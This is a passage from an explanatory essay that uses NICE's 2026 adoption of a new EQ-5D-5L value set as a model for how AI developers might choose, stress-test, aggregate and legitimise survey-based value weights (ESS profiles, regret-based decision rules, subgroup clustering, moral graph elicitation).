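OHE, a health economics research organisation whose researchers had helped produce the rejected set, accepted that the doubts made its use by NICE "untenable", but criticised NICE for standing by "a 30-year old algorithm". Both complaints were reasonable, because NICE's existing weights were old and it couldn't trust the newer ones. In 2019, NICE expected data collection and analysis for a replacement to finish by mid-2021. The replacement came out on 24 March 2026 (Walker, 2026, *New EQ-5D-5L value set for the UK*). A developer who keeps an old profile temporarily could also end up using it for years.

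The new study had much stricter checks. NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) describes an independent team that reviewed the study plan, checked the data at times set in advance, and looked for errors in the modelling. Researchers also recalculated 39 past decisions with the new weights:

| Type of medicine | Median change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | −12% |
| Other medicines that extend life | −9% |
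| Other medicines that don't extend life | +59% |

OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* gives similar scores for the worst possible health state, −0.59 in the old set and −0.57 in the new one. But the new set gives higher scores on average and puts mild and moderate health problems closer together. In an invented example, a treatment improves someone's health from 0.6 to 0.8 for five years, a gain of 1 QALY. If the new set scores the same two states at 0.75 and 0.85, the gain is only 0.5 QALYs and the cost per QALY doubles. A medicine that gives someone an extra year in the worse of these two states now adds 0.75 QALYs instead of 0.6, so its cost per QALY falls by 20%.

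Changes this large can reverse a decision. NICE's threshold for recommending a medicine is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. If a migraine medicine cost £25,000 per QALY with the old weights, the median increase of 59% would raise that to about £40,000, which is above the threshold (own calculation).

NICE announced before the consultation that the recalculation was an educational exercise and would not influence whether it adopted the new weights. This made it harder to choose the weights based on the results they produced. An AI developer could likewise decide whether a new survey is good enough before testing which of the system's choices it changes.

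NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it was adopting the new set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), an article from the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. In its consultation, NICE planned to use the new weights only for evaluations that start after the change and not to reopen old recommendations just because the weights were different. Companies then know which rules apply to them, but two similar medicines can get different results because one evaluation began earlier.

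It is also unclear how much of the difference reflects a change in what people value. OHE reports that anxiety or depression and usual activities now count for relatively more, and mobility and self-care for less, but the questionnaire and the interview method changed too. A developer who replaces the old ESS value portraits with the new ones will have the same difficulty.

NICE's approach may be too slow for AI, where a product can be obsolete before a seven-year review ends. The committees that make NICE's recommendations already have flexibility for patients whom the new weights might disadvantage, and NICE plans to promote it. Many AI systems lack this safeguard. A system that applies its weights automatically would need someone to notice such cases.

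### A range of weights

Suppose a town asks an AI system whether its library should open or close on Sundays. Closing scores 0.6 under religiosity and −0.4 under permissiveness, while opening scores 0.2 under both. If religiosity has weight w and permissiveness has weight 1 − w, the weighted sum is w − 0.4 for closing and 0.2 for opening, so closing is better if w is above 0.6.

The main survey gives a weight of 0.62, and a system with only that number would recommend closing. But a different question about religion gives 0.50, and another survey gives 0.66. The developer considers all three plausible and assigns each a probability (all numbers are invented):

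| Weight | Probability | Score for closing | Score for opening | Regret if it closes | Regret if it opens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 50% | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.66 | 30% | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.06 |

Regret is the difference between the score of the chosen option and the score of the best option at the same weight. The system could use the table in three ways:

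- **Averaging.** The system multiplies each score by its probability and adds the results. Closing gets 0.208 and opening 0.200, so it recommends closing.
- **Minimising the largest regret.** Closing could turn out to be worse by 0.10, but opening by only 0.06. The system recommends opening.
- **Deferring.** Some plausible weights are above 0.6 and others below it, so the system explains the disagreement and leaves the decision to the town council.

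Averaging uses all the available information, but with a weighted sum, the average score is the same as the score at the average weight, which is 0.608 here. The developer could therefore enter 0.608 as an exact number and get the same recommendation. The result also depends on probabilities that are hard to justify. The developer can use sampling theory to estimate how likely another sample is to give a certain weight, but not how likely a different question about religion is to be the right one. If the developer gave 0.50 a probability of 30% and 0.66 a probability of 20%, closing would score 0.192 and the system would recommend opening.

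Minimising the largest regret doesn't require probabilities, which helps when the doubt is about the question itself. But the result depends only on the highest and lowest weights. For a choice between two options scored by weighted sums, the rule is equivalent to using the midpoint of those two weights, here 0.58. If the developer added a survey with a weight of 0.72, the midpoint would rise to 0.61 and the system would recommend closing. Anyone who wanted a particular result would therefore have a reason to argue for including or excluding an extreme survey.

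This rule can also favour a compromise that is never the best choice. Suppose the library could open for half the day, with scores halfway between those for opening and closing. The half-day option's largest regret would be 0.05, less than for either of the other options, so the system would recommend it. Averaging would not recommend it, because a score halfway between two others can't be higher than both.

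Deferring avoids a recommendation that the data don't support, but someone still has to make the decision. The range in this example is 0.16 wide. If thresholds were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two values conflicted as often as in the European table, the system would defer on about 3% of all decisions about values, or about 28,000 a day if it handled a million (own calculations). Including every source of error would widen the range and make the system defer more often.

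In an ordinary conversation, the system can ask the user a short question about what matters to them, and the answer will often reveal more than a national profile. Asking the user doesn't work for the library, because the result also affects other residents, but the council can consult those residents, and they can vote the council out.

### Using the survey as a check

A survey can be useful even if no system tries to match it. *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, for example, used the ESS to find out whose answers the models matched poorly. On a scale where 1 means identical answers, the average score was 0.09 higher in Sweden than in Bulgaria. Muslims had the lowest average of the social and religious groups studied.

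A developer who finds such a gap can investigate it before deciding whether to change the model. The paper suggests that most models either refused to answer the questions about gender equality and same-sex couples or supported equal rights. The developer might decide to keep those answers and correct the model where it misunderstands what Muslims believe. If the survey were the target, the system would have to reduce both kinds of disagreement.

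This use also tolerates more error, since an error of a few points rarely changes whether a gap deserves attention. However, a check accomplishes little if the developer can ignore it. The survey questions and results may also have been in the models' training data. The paper describes this as very likely for the WVS and gives it as one reason for using the ESS.

### Groups within a country and values in context

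National profiles can hide disagreements that matter to the decision. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) give the example of security, which some people associate with gun control and others with owning a gun. They suggest either finding a separate consensus for each group or treating "public security" and "personal security" as different values, instead of averaging the opposed views.

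Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues' method finds such groups. When all the European countries are in one group, the religiosity weights of two countries differ by 0.23 on average. With two groups, the average difference within a group is 0.11, and with 11 groups it is 0.01 (own calculations from the published distances). The method also works within a population. In the Dutch energy consultation, it sorted 876 participants into between one and 45 groups, depending on how far the participants were assumed to compromise. With eight groups, supplying the rest of the Netherlands with sustainable energy ranked first in one group and last in another.

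The smallest groups are also the least stable. With 45 groups, many contained only one person, and a new sample would probably produce different groups. A developer would also need to know which group a user belongs to, and guessing this from age or religion could easily lead to stereotyping.

The ESS study suggests that such guesses would often be wrong. Country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how well a model matched individual respondents. Adding 15 characteristics, such as education and religion, raised this to 28% to 43%, which still left most of the variation unexplained. But group profiles can't simply replace national ones, because the differences between countries hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of people.

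The results also depended on the questions. For the 21 value portraits alone, country explained much less of the variation for most models. This suggests that national profiles are more informative about views on specific issues than about abstract values, though the study measured how well models matched people, not how people's values vary.

Klingefjord and colleagues use a chatbot to interview people about one kind of request, such as how a parent should handle disobedient children, instead of asking general questions. For each person, the chatbot writes a "values card" summarising what they consider important in that situation. Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser for that situation. A "moral graph" records these judgements for each situation and is meant to guide a model's replies.

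"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" reports a test of moral graph elicitation, which maps the values that participants judge wiser than others. The test used a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Of the participants, 89% felt well represented, and about the same share considered the final graph fair, even if others hadn't voted their value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

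This method solves one of the main problems with the European weights, because nobody has to infer views on divorce from a question about religion. But three requests are very few compared with what people ask a chatbot. It is also unclear whether another sample, or another chatbot as interviewer, would produce the same graph. None of the six criteria requires the graph to be reproducible in this way. Participants' satisfaction isn't evidence that it is, since two groups could each be satisfied with a different graph.

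### Stable values can still lack authority

If ten surveys in a row found that 94% of Georgians consider religion important, the profile would be very stable. Someone could still object to a system that discouraged a non-religious Georgian woman from divorcing because most of her neighbours are religious. More interviews wouldn't answer this objection, because it concerns whether the majority has the right to decide for her.

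A candidate who wins an election with 50.3% of the vote might lose another one held a week later, but the result still counts because people accepted the procedure beforehand. Survey respondents haven't accepted any such procedure. They answered questions for researchers, and nobody told them that their answers might determine how an AI system treats other people.

Survey respondents might have answered differently if they had known how their answers would be used. OHE describes this problem with the health weights. The interviews asked people to imagine their own health, and the resulting weights tend to favour treatments that extend life. But when researchers ask how the health service should spend money on people who are dying, many would put quality of life before a longer life. A Pole who calls religion very important could likewise think that a public AI system should be neutral about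 it.

There is still a good argument for using surveys, because without them the values in an AI system may come mostly from its developers or from the people who speak up. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that only about 6.5% of Parisians voted in Paris's 2023 participatory budget, in which residents choose how to spend public money. They also cite research showing that low participation benefits wealthier residents. A random survey includes many people who would never attend a meeting.

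Including people in a survey doesn't guarantee them influence. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that minorities have almost no influence when the aggregation rule uses p = 1. They recommend the rule that limits the largest gap for decisions such as replacing stairs with ramps, which few people need but which matter greatly to those who do. Another solution is not to use the profile for some decisions, for instance by giving everyone the same information about divorce law whatever the national weights are.

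Public deliberation could give the values more authority. Through NICE Listens, NICE asks members of the public to study an ethical question, hear from experts who disagree, and make recommendations together. The next topic is AI in health and care. NICE uses these discussions alongside scientific evidence and its committees' judgement, so the participants don't make the final decision.

However, deliberation would make the stability problem worse. Abia Alonso and colleagues note that a formula always gives the same result for the same data, while the result of a discussion depends on who takes part and how it goes. Two citizens' panels could study the same question for a month and reach opposite conclusions, and the developer would then have to decide whether to convene another panel.
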